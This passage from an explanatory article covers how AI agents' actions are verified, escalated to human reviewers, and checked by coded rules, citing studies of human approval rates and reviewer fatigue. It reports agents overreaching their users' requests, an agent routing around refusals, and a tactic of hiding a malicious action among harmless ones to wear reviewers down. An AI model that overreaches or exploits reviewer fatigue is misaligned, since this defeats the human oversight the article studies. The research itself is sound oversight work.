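One safeguard is to give code only the conditions that all four models classify as decidable. On regulatory text, this selected 33 conditions, of which 32 were decidable according to the reference labels, a precision of 97%. It worked because one cautious model was enough to exclude conditions that the others had wrongly classified as decidable. However, 121 of the 153 decidable conditions still went to a judge. GPT-4o alone did about as well, with 40 of its 41 selections correct, but nobody could have known beforehand to rely on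 it.

On the credit agent's rules, the four models unanimously classified 41 conditions as decidable, but seven of those needed judgement, so precision fell to 83%. Opus, the most cautious model on these rules, wrongly classified only seven conditions as decidable in total. The other three models must therefore have made all seven errors too, so a vote could not correct them.

The fall from 97% to 83% depends partly on how mixed conditions are labelled. The reference labels for the credit agent's rules came from the rule set's grading-method field, which was set to "both" for 20 of the 73 conditions. Rhodes counted these as judgement, which is reasonable if "both" means that code can check one part and a judge has to assess the rest. If they count as decidable instead, only four judgement conditions remain, and Opus over-claimed on one of them. Unanimity could then have been wrong at most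 once in 41 cases, a precision of about 98%. Much of the apparent danger therefore comes from mixed conditions like the disclosure rule, which a designer could split in two.

The study is also limited by having a single author and few judgement conditions. The credit agent's rules include only 24, even on the stricter count, which leaves margins of error about 35 percentage points wide. A model assigned the reference labels for the regulatory text. As a check, one person sorted 53 whole FINRA rules without seeing the models' answers. The models again agreed poorly with each other (kappas of 0.34 to 0.48), but this time all four leaned towards caution, so the pattern of opposite errors on regulatory text may not hold for other material.

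### Testing the check itself

If the models' labels are unreliable, another approach is to write code for a condition and test whether it works, but it is hard to choose what to test the code against. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a method that translates written policies into code and uses agreement with a model judge as the final criterion. Rhodes tried a similar test on 173 conditions from the EU AI Act and found that it measured the wrong thing.

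The test accepted 43 conditions, of which 79% were decidable. For 16 of the 43, the judge had given the same verdict in every case, so matching it was easy. Of the other 27, 67% were decidable, only slightly more than the 62% among all conditions whose verdicts varied. Code can reproduce a judge's verdicts even when the question needs judgement, and it will also reproduce any blind spot the judge shares with the models that sorted the conditions.

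Rhodes's alternative, called COVER, treats a unanimous vote only as a nomination. A model writes a check for the condition, which consists of a few facts to read from the record of an action and a coded rule that combines them. For the disclosure deadline, the facts would be two timestamps. The condition goes to code only if the check passes four tests:

- The check must not hand the whole question back to a model, for instance by reading a single "fact" called "disclosure is adequate".
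- The facts must come from records that the agent cannot write.
- Changing one of the facts must be able to change the result.
- Rewording the record without changing its meaning must leave the result the same.

A condition goes to a judge if its check fails any of these, crashes, or lacks a fact it needs. Conditions with a unanimous vote are tested first, and the rest can be tested if there is budget left.

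In a test with 36 synthetic records, COVER assigned 20 of the credit agent's 73 conditions to code, and three of those 20 needed judgement. Unanimity alone assigned 41 to code, and seven of those needed judgement. COVER therefore made four fewer errors, but it removed 27% of the calls to a judge, compared with 56% for unanimity.

COVER accepted about half as many conditions as the unanimous vote, but precision rose only from 83% to 85%. Picking 20 of the 41 unanimous conditions at random would have left between three and four errors on average, about as many as COVER left. The tests are somewhat informative. When Rhodes required the result to survive half of the rewordings, precision was 67%, no better than accepting every condition, and it rose to 85% when the result had to survive all of them. But the experiment doesn't show that COVER selects conditions better than a simple vote, only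 that it accepts fewer.

Part of the weakness is that a model still reads the facts from the record. One check relied on whether the "agent gave restructuring advice", which is itself a judgement. The check looked stable because the model gave the same answer every time. A check can also pass all four tests while covering only part of a rule. One obligation had three clauses, but its check covered only one of them. Rhodes concludes that the boundary has to be settled before deployment. For a firm with a manageable number of rules, the safest way is probably to have people sort the rules and read the checks.

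### Attested evidence

COVER requires facts to come from attested evidence, meaning records that infrastructure produces and the agent can't write or alter. This requirement is useful no matter who does the sorting. For example, one of the credit agent's rules forbade it to set the consent field to "true" without the customer's explicit consent. Because the agent fills in that field itself, checking it could only show that the agent had claimed to have consent.

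Whether an automated verifier can settle a question depends on the available records as well as the wording of the rule. In an example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), an agent's log lists three emails, while an independent gateway has recorded four. The agent's log would look the same whether or not the agent had sent an unauthorised fourth email, so no procedure can establish from that log alone that the agent sent only authorised emails. With the gateway's record and a complete list of permissions, a verifier can look up whether each email was authorised.

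*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes one way to produce such records. A separate component has to sign every request the agent makes with credentials to an outside service, and it writes a record each time it signs or refuses. It signs the records with a key the agent doesn't hold and links each one to the record before it, so that later changes can be detected. Edits to files on the user's machine don't pass through this component, so the agent's own software reports them and the record labels them as self-reported. In the branch case, a deletion on the shared server could have an attested record, while a deletion on the user's laptop might have only the agent's own report.

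*Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that a valid signature shows who produced a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is complete or true. According to *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), an operator with access to both the database and the signing system could rewrite the history and sign it again, and only somebody with an earlier copy could prove it. So even if an agent can't tamper with the evidence, the company running it may be able to. *Auditable Agents* (2026) found that only two of the approaches it surveyed had even the basic protection of records that would reveal tampering.

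### Coded checks compared with a model judge

Code can be considerably more accurate than a model when it can read the relevant facts. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 tasks for agents that operate desktop programs, with coded checks that inspect the result. The paper compares the checks with a model judge on 120 completed tasks that people had also assessed. The coded checks matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, while the model judge matched it on 95. The gap was smaller on the individual items in each task, where the coded checks matched the human verdict 97.3% of the time and the model judge 92.2%.

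In one case, an agent had to enter "alpha" and "beta" in two neighbouring spreadsheet cells but typed both words into one. The result looks almost right in a screenshot, but code that reads the spreadsheet file finds the mistake immediately.

The judge had only screenshots and a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, so its limited access affected the result as well as its method. A model that could open the spreadsheet file might have done much better. Wei and colleagues also left out 17 tasks that code couldn't fully check, so the comparison covers only questions suited to code.

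The coded checks needed many repairs before they reached 113. In 450 trial runs, Wei and colleagues found 76 cases where the check was wrong rather than the agent. One check for darktable, a photo program, looked for image tags in a database file where the program no longer kept them, so it failed an agent that had done everything correctly. Comparing the checks with a model judge's verdicts exposed these errors, and an automated procedure repaired 68 of them, raising agreement with the human verdicts from 85% to 94%. A model judge can therefore help find faults in coded checks even when it is less accurate than they are.

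Code can't settle some questions. In a diagram, it can confirm that two boxes and an arrow exist, but it may not be able to tell whether the arrow appears to connect them. Hong and colleagues found that their coded checks could not enforce four kinds of requirement: rules about tone, rules against inventing information, rules about following a procedure in order, and rules that rely on common sense. An example of the last kind is an airline's instruction not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, since code can't determine what counts as asking.

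A designer can sometimes narrow such a rule until code can check it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce that perfectly, but it would refuse a customer who writes "I want my money back for the ruined trip". The airline has to decide whether to accept those refusals or pay for a model or a person to read the message.

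## When escalating to a person is worth its cost

Paying someone to read every message about compensation makes sense for the airline only if the mistakes this person prevents would cost more than the reading. Whenever a verifier could allow, block or escalate an action, a designer can likewise estimate the average cost of each option and choose the cheapest.

### The costs of allowing, blocking and asking

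The calculation needs six quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the action is harmful, *L* the loss if a harmful action runs, and *B* the loss from blocking a good action. Let *c* be the cost of asking a person, which covers the arbiter's time and the agent's wait. The arbiter stops a share *h* of harmful actions and refuses a share *f* of good ones.

| Option | Average cost |
|---|---|
| **Allow** | *pL* |
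| **Block** | (1 − *p*)*B* |
| **Escalate** | *c* + *p*(1 − *h*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fB* |

Each escalation costs *c*, plus any losses from the arbiter's misses and false alarms. In an example with invented numbers, a harmful action costs $10,000, blocking a good action costs $20, each escalation costs $5, and the arbiter blocks 3% of good actions. The table compares an arbiter who stops 90% of harmful actions with one who stops 13.6%, a figure from the research on human reviewers in the next section.

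| Chance of harm | Allow | Block | Ask (*h* = 0.9) | Ask (*h* = 0.136) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.02%** | $2.00 | $20.00 | $5.80 | $7.33 |
| **0.2%** | $20.00 | $19.96 | $7.60 | $22.88 |
| **1%** | $100.00 | $19.80 | $15.59 | $91.99 |
| **3%** | $300.00 | $19.40 | $35.58 | $264.78 |

With the better arbiter, escalation is the cheapest option when *p* is between about 0.0006 and 0.014 (one chance in 1,600 and one in 71). Below that range, it is cheaper to allow the action. Above it, blocking is cheaper than asking a person, even though these are the most dangerous actions, because this arbiter approves a tenth of harmful actions. At a 3% chance of harm, those approvals alone cost $30 on average, which is more than a block costs.

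With the weaker arbiter, escalation never has the lowest expected loss. It becomes better than allowing the action only once the chance of harm passes 0.4%, and by then blocking the action is better than both.

Escalating helps most where allowing and blocking have the same expected cost, at *p* = *B*/(*L* + *B*), or about 0.2% in the example. Comparing the costs at that point shows that escalation is worth considering, whatever the value of *p*, only if *h* − *f* is greater than *c*/*B* + *c*/*L*. In the example that sum is 0.25, so an arbiter who refuses 3% of good actions has to stop more than 28% of harmful ones.

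Once the loss *L* is large, its exact size hardly affects this condition. Higher stakes are therefore a reason to block an action, but they don't make a weak arbiter worth consulting. The cost of a wrongful block matters much more. If a block wasted an overnight job worth $200, even the arbiter who stops 13.6% of harmful actions would be worth asking when the chance of harm was between about 0.8% and 2.1%. If the agent can find another way to do the task, as Codex does after more than half of its refusals, a block costs little, so there is less reason to interrupt anyone.

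### The reject option and learning to defer

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970 on classifiers that can decline to answer. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections. In the simplest form of his rule, a classifier answers only if its chance of being right is high enough to justify the risk of an error.

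*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same kind of threshold for a language model. The model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 minus the ratio of the cost of asking to the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as asking, the threshold is 75%. The threshold falls as the relative cost of asking rises. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, puts the cost of a human review at about 0.64 of the cost of an undetected error. Under this rule, a moderator model with those costs should escalate only when its chance of being right is below 36%.

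This version of the rule assumes that the person is always right (*h* = 1 and *f* = 0). In the earlier example, escalation is then the best option for any chance of harm between 0.05% and 75%. If the arbiter instead misses one harmful action in ten and refuses 3% of good ones, the upper limit falls to 1.4%. A designer who assumes a perfect arbiter will therefore send people many cases that the verifier should block.

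Chow also assumed that the true probabilities are known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that in practice they usually aren't, and cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities are far off.

Learning to defer, a later approach, takes the person's errors into account. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) credits Madras and colleagues (2018) with presenting deferral as a way to improve the accuracy and fairness of a model and a person working together. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) then developed a method for training the model and its deferral rule together, which approaches the best combination as the data grow. A model trained this way can focus on the cases the person finds hard and defer the cases the person handles better than it does.

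*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a formula for when a junior model should consult a senior one. At the last step of a task, the junior should escalate if its chance of success is below *q* − *c*/*L*, where *q* is the senior's chance of success, *c* is the penalty for asking, and *L* is the loss from a failure. If *c* is 5% of *L* and the senior succeeds 90% of the time, the junior should ask whenever its own chance is below 85%. If the senior succeeds 60% of the time, the threshold falls to 55%. The threshold is higher earlier in the task, because escalating also saves the junior's remaining steps.

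### Signals for the chance and size of harm

A verifier can't measure *p* or *L* directly, so designers rely on signals that should vary with them. Every common signal fails in some situations, and none helps if the verifier misclassifies a question of judgement as a decidable one.

The simplest signal is the model's own confidence. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, asked GPT-4-turbo which of two chatbot answers people would prefer and how sure it was. Its stated confidence was higher for a right verdict than for a wrong one only 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Sending people the verdicts with the lowest stated confidence would have been little better than picking verdicts at random.

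DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found similar problems in eight models, including some newer than GPT-4-turbo, such as GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3.5. The models had to predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether readers labelled a comment toxic, and then act on the prediction or escalate. The researchers inferred each model's belief about its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. On average, GPT-5-mini's estimate of its accuracy was 80%, close to the true 78%, but it was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one toxicity condition.

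A model that is given its accuracy may still escalate at the wrong point. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave models an accuracy figure for each case, GPT-5-mini escalated half the time at an accuracy of about 53%, while Llama 3.3 70B still escalated more than half the time at accuracies near 100%. Telling GPT-5-mini to weigh an error four times as heavily as an escalation raised its share of correct escalation decisions from 65% to 76%, and more reasoning raised it to 87%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained a small Qwen model to write out the comparison of expected costs, after which it decided almost every case correctly. Without the accuracy figure, however, it made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. Code can reliably compare two costs, so it seems safer to use a model only to estimate the inputs.

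Disagreement between judges is often more informative than one judge's confidence. Jung and colleagues ran the same model five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and measured how much the answers agreed. Using this agreement as the measure of confidence cut GPT-4-turbo's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 22 percentage points to about 10. Examples with random labels cut the gap to 11 points, so most of the improvement didn't depend on imitating real people.

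Judges can also agree because they share an error, as Rhodes's four models did on seven of the credit agent's rules. When they disagree, they may differ in their tolerance for risk rather than about the facts. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers who labelled 125 actions by coding agents. The "cautious" reviewer called 45 safe and the "pragmatic" one called 87 safe. Referring such a case to one person only adds that person's tolerance for risk, so the organisation would do better to decide how much risk it accepts and write that into its policy.

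Irreversibility is one sign that the loss *L* may be large. AWS's *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends letting agents take low-risk, reversible actions alone, notifying an operator of medium-risk ones, and requiring approval for anything high-risk or irreversible. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) proposes giving each tool a fixed risk score and sending a request to a security officer if the riskiest tool it needs scores above one limit or the model's uncertainty is above another. The paper illustrates this design with two scenarios but does not test it.

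A fixed risk score for a tool doesn't reflect what the agent does with it. A routine firewall change would go to the human arbiter every time, even if it had only a one in 100,000 chance of causing a $10,000 loss, which is an expected loss of ten cents. Separate limits on the chance and size of harm don't combine the two, so a request just under both limits would run without review, although its expected loss could be far larger.

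Missing authority, where nobody entitled to approve the action has done so, is a good reason to ask a person, who may be able to supply it. Escalation fails if the verifier mistakes a vague request for consent, as Anthropic's classifier did, or if the question goes to the wrong person. In the branch case, a user who doesn't know about the colleague's work would probably approve the deletion, so *h* is close to zero and the question should go to the colleague or whoever is responsible for the server.

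Novelty is a useful signal for escalation because a model can be confidently wrong about a situation unlike any in its training. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish it from ambiguity, where the model has seen similar cases but the available evidence doesn't determine the answer. More training examples can make a novel case familiar, while an ambiguous case may need a fact the model was never given. But most unfamiliar actions are harmless, such as the first use of a company's new server, and an attacker can make a harmful action look familiar.

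Finally, anyone affected, such as a user or customer, can ask for a person. They may know something the verifier doesn't, but they can ask only if they know about the action, and the colleague on leave doesn't. Requests also tend to come late. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that human workers could make up for the agent's technical limits but were much less effective once a customer was upset. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative, before the automatic trigger, resolved the problem and partly repaired the customer's mood. Upset customers may have had harder problems, which could explain some of the difference, but the finding suggests that a complaint is a poor substitute for an earlier trigger. The same applies to the count of repeated blocks in Claude Code and Codex.

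### Calibrating a threshold

Even a poorly calibrated signal can be useful if a designer checks it against human decisions. *Trust or Escalate* (ICLR 2025) sets out a method for this. The designer chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%. People then label a few hundred sample cases, and the model judges the same cases and gives a confidence score for each.

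The procedure starts with a strict threshold, so that the model decides only the cases where it is most confident, and counts how often the model disagrees with people on those cases. It then calculates the highest true disagreement rate reasonably consistent with that count. If this upper bound is below 10%, the procedure lowers the threshold slightly and tests again. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed.

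Suppose the model decides 200 of the sample cases at some threshold and disagrees with people on 16. The observed rate of 8% is low enough, but a true rate of 11% could easily produce the same count, so the threshold fails. With 12 disagreements, the upper bound would be about 9% and the threshold would pass. This allowance for luck makes a large difference. On a set of chatbot comparisons with a target of 85%, Jung and colleagues' method met the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials. Setting GPT-4's threshold from the observed rate alone met the target in only 54%.

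"Escalate" in the paper's title mostly means passing a case to a stronger model. A cheap model judges first, and two costlier ones follow if it isn't confident enough. On the chatbot comparisons, the three models decided 63% of cases, and GPT-4 handled fewer than a fifth of those. In a verifier built this way, the remaining 37% would go to a person or to a default.

The guarantee assumes that the sample cases and later cases are drawn independently from the same population. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and judging answers from others, and the method still met its targets more than 90% of the time. The population would change much more if the agent received new tools or an attacker looked for actions the verifier wrongly trusts. The designer would also need to recalibrate after replacing the judge model.

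The method also guarantees agreement with the majority of human labellers, who can be wrong. If labellers approve harmful actions because they don't read them, a well-calibrated verifier will approve those actions too. And the guarantee holds only on average, so a verifier could meet it while getting every database deletion wrong.

Averages are especially misleading when harm is rare. If 20 actions in 1,000 are harmful, a verifier that allows everything agrees with a perfect reviewer 98% of the time. A designer should therefore set a separate target for misses, but checking that a verifier meets it takes many more harmful examples than most teams have. To show with 90% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, a verifier would have to catch about 230 harmful actions without missing any. Anthropic's set of real overeager actions contained 52. Precise cut-offs are also easier to calculate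 than to check. Showing that fewer than 0.06% of allowed actions are harmful, the lower cut-off in the cost example, would take a random sample of more than 3,800 allowed actions with no harmful ones among them.

### Limited reviewer time

The cost formula treats each case separately, but an arbiter with forty cases waiting also has to decide which to read first. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) ranks cases by how much a person would improve the result (the algorithm's expected error minus the person's) rather than by uncertainty.

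In a test on eye photographs used to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, doctors had an error rate of about 5.5% and the algorithm about 4%. Dividing the images between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%, even though the algorithm was better on average. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, so doctors could skip those and use the time to have several doctors examine each difficult image.

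An agent's errors differ in cost as well as likelihood, so the benefit of escalating is the cost of the cheaper automatic option minus the cost of escalating. For example, a formatting change might have a 50% chance of causing $30 of damage, and a deletion might have a 0.2% chance of causing $10,000. With the other amounts from the earlier example and an arbiter who stops 90% of harmful actions, reviewing the formatting change saves $3.20 on average and reviewing the deletion saves $12.36. The arbiter should therefore review the deletion first, even though the verifier's verdict on the formatting change is far less certain. If some cases take longer to review, the arbiter should rank all cases by the saving per minute.

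Each case the arbiter doesn't reach in time needs a default. Under the formula, the default is to allow or block the action, whichever costs less. In the example, that means allowing it if the chance of harm is below 0.2%. Few verifiers can estimate such a small chance reliably, so a cautious team would block every unread action that is irreversible. AWS recommends monitoring the queue's length and setting a time limit, after which the case passes to a second reviewer or a safe default applies.

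A long queue also makes each question more expensive. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models this with a deferral cost that depends on how many cases are already waiting. If delays raised the cost of asking in the example from $5 to $15, escalation would be worthwhile only when the chance of harm was between about 0.17% and 0.43%. If asking cost more than about $17, escalation would never be worthwhile.

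The arbiter's accuracy can fall as the workload grows. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the usual 50. It assumes that people improve as they warm up and then get worse as they tire, so each referral affects how well the person will handle later ones.

Turan simulated the effect for coding agents, using the 125 labelled actions and an imaginary reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the verifier escalated everything, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When it escalated 64% of the actions, 42% got through, because the reviewer was less tired. As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from the assumption that reviewers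 tire in this way. Two-thirds of the actions in the test set were dangerous, which is also unusual. Still, the simulation shows that a verifier can't treat *h* as fixed when deciding how much to escalate.

An attacker could exploit this by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time if the verifier escalated 88% of routine actions. If it escalated only 26%, the attack failed until the attacker added about 100.

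OpenAI applied similar reasoning to a tool that reviews code and reports possible bugs to programmers. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, say a report is worth showing when the expected saving outweighs the effort of checking it plus the expected damage from a false alarm. They chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people switch off tools that waste their time. By OpenAI's own count, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the tool's comments. That balance suits bug reports because programmers can usually fix a missed bug later, but a verifier that guards irreversible actions needs to miss fewer problems.

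### Sending a person part of a case

Teams can also save reviewers' time by asking them to judge only part of a case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) worked out which parts to send to people, using peer review of scientific papers as the example. They divided each review into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and whether the evidence supports the claims. A language model scores all ten, people judge only a few, and a statistical model combines the scores to predict the paper's average rating.

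Their rule gives each aspect a value by multiplying how much the human judgement on that aspect affects the final rating by how much of that judgement remains uncertain once the model's score is known. A large gap between the model's scores and people's doesn't by itself raise that value. If the model always scores originality two points too high, subtracting two points corrects it without asking anyone. But only a person can tell the papers apart if the model gives nearly all of them the same score.

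Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2019 and 2021. With GPT-5-mini's scores alone, the predictions were off by about 0.70 points on a ten-point scale. Adding human judgements on three aspects reduced the error to 0.475, about the same as the 0.481 from human judgements on all ten. A rule that sent people the aspects with the largest expected disagreement between model and human did clearly worse. So did a rule based on importance alone, which was often worse than choosing aspects at random.

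The rule picked the same three aspects for every paper: evidence for the claims, originality and significance. A fixed list would have worked just as well on this material, so the experiment supports choosing questions carefully more than choosing them anew for each case. A language model extracted the human judgements from already published reviews, which came with the ratings that the system had to predict. When Tan and colleagues used one reviewer's judgements to predict the other reviewers' ratings, the chosen aspects helped slightly less. They make no claim about time saved, since a reviewer still has to read the paper.

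Ethics was never among the chosen aspects because fewer than 4% of reviews mentioned it, which left the rule almost no variation to learn from. Tan and colleagues recommend that the organisation name such subjects in advance and always send them to a person, which adds one question per paper and hardly changes the accuracy. A company deploying agents faces the same problem with rare but serious matters such as legal compliance, because a rule learned from past cases will give little weight to anything that seldom came up in them.

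### A trial in breast screening

The strongest evidence that a machine score can direct human attention comes from medicine. In the MASAI trial in Sweden, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination, as is standard there. In the other group, an AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The system also marked suspicious areas on the images.

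*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group than in the control group (61,248 versus 109,692). Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, with no significant increase in false positives.

Finding more cancers at screening doesn't show how many the radiologists missed, so the trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65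 to 1.18). The upper limit of 1.18 is within the 20% increase the researchers had decided beforehand to accept, so AI-supported reading met the standard of being no worse, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who got a clear result, was 98.5% in both groups.

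Radiologists in the AI group had the marked images as well as the score, so the trial can't separate the benefit of directing their time from the benefit of pointing to suspicious areas. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

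At least one radiologist read every examination in the trial, and the score decided only whether a second would read it too. By contrast, no person reads an action that an agent's verifier allows. Removing the remaining radiologist would be a much larger step than removing the second. In the retrospective study of the scoring system, the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but only 45% of the interval cancers. If radiologists had read only the examinations with the top score, no one would have read the examinations for the other cancers, which scored 9 or below.

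## How well people judge the cases that reach them

The weaker arbiter in the cost example stops 13.6% of harmful actions. That figure comes from a study Anthropic published in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. Independent experiments and surveys that year also found that people approve many actions they should stop, but their estimates of how many vary widely.

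### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous. The auto mode classifier judged the same commands.

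The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them blocked, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column matters most to anyone who wants a person to double-check what the classifier allows. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. A second review by people like them would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, so the ones it missed seem to have been harder for people too.

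People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of that drop may be because testers who approve everything unread get through more prompts, so they make up more of the later results. Turan's simulation of tired reviewers assumed that they make no mistakes at first, but these testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

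These numbers warrant caution. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a decision to defend, although an outside vendor recorded the answers. Because every planted command was dangerous, the study measured only misses, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers were also paid to finish a task in a test environment, with code that wasn't theirs, so they had little reason to worry about deleting it.

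Anthropic's study tested whether auto mode was as safe as an average user clicking through prompts out of habit. It answers that question fairly well, but it doesn't show what a person would catch with enough time, relevant evidence and an instruction to look for danger.

### Approval rates and harm in real sessions

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. It regards this as a sign that many click through by reflex, but the evidence is weak, because even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly everything if harmful prompts are rare. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read some of the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, which is better evidence that people find the prompts a burden.

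Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026, using sessions that its safety system had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database. At that level or above, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was higher for manually approved sessions at every level of severity.

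These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety system flags. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of which contained serious unintended harm. If the system flagged all the harmful sessions, and flagged 95 sessions in total in manual mode and 250 in auto mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions in either group, so nobody outside the company can rule this out.

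Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic had advised against relying on auto mode for important infrastructure. If people followed that advice, auto mode sessions would have done less damage to production systems because they touched fewer of them.

The grader had to decide whether the user had asked for the action, the question that Anthropic's classifier most often got wrong in March, when it accepted vague requests as consent. A grader with the same weakness would count some of the classifier's mistakes as actions the user had requested, making auto mode look safer than it was. The field data are consistent with the tester study but add little independent support for it.

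### Two independent experiments

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

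One group of participants approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participant. The third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Group | Prompts per person | Overreach prompts approved | Overreach actions that ran |
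|---|---|---|---|
| **Approve every action** | 18.0 | 96 of 238 (40%) | 96 of 238 (40%) |
| **Model reviews first** | 10.0 | 142 of 308 (46%) | 142 of 308 (46%) |
| **Standing rules** | 10.9 | 133 of 199 (67%) | 148 of 245 (60%) |

The standing rules protected people least, mainly because most of them sent the decision back to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

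The 67% approval rate overstates how permissive this group was, because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category got no prompts about it. But 60% of all overreach actions in this group ran, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action, so the missing prompts can't account for the whole gap. The experiment can't show why people with rules approved more. They may have felt they had already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups said they felt in control.

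The group with the model reviewer is the closest to an escalation system. The model acted as the verifier and sent every participant all seven overreach actions and only three of the required ones. Participants still approved nearly half of the overreach actions. They saw about half as many prompts as the people who were asked to approve every action, but did no better. They spent about two minutes in total deciding, so there was little fatigue for a shorter list to reduce.

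Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Calling the airport to confirm a flight counted as overreach, but 30 of the 34 people asked to approve every action allowed it, perhaps because they would have welcomed the call. A stronger sign of poor judgement is that participants in the standing-rules group approved 24 of the 56 prompts for overreach actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. However, nobody's real money or messages were at stake, and Yan tested only a single short session.

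The other experiment varied how much the reviewer knew. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user has told the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent asks to send the auditor a file with an ordinary name, and the request doesn't show that the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

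Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the user's original instruction and an organised record of the relevant steps still approved 24.2%. They took a median of 33 seconds instead of 16, and approved 85.8% of the legitimate requests instead of 91.7%.

| Reviewers | Bad requests shown to each | Share of bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
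| **Anthropic, testers** | 1 per session | 14% |
| **Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt** | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| **Hossain and colleagues, organised evidence** | 6 of 12 | 76% |
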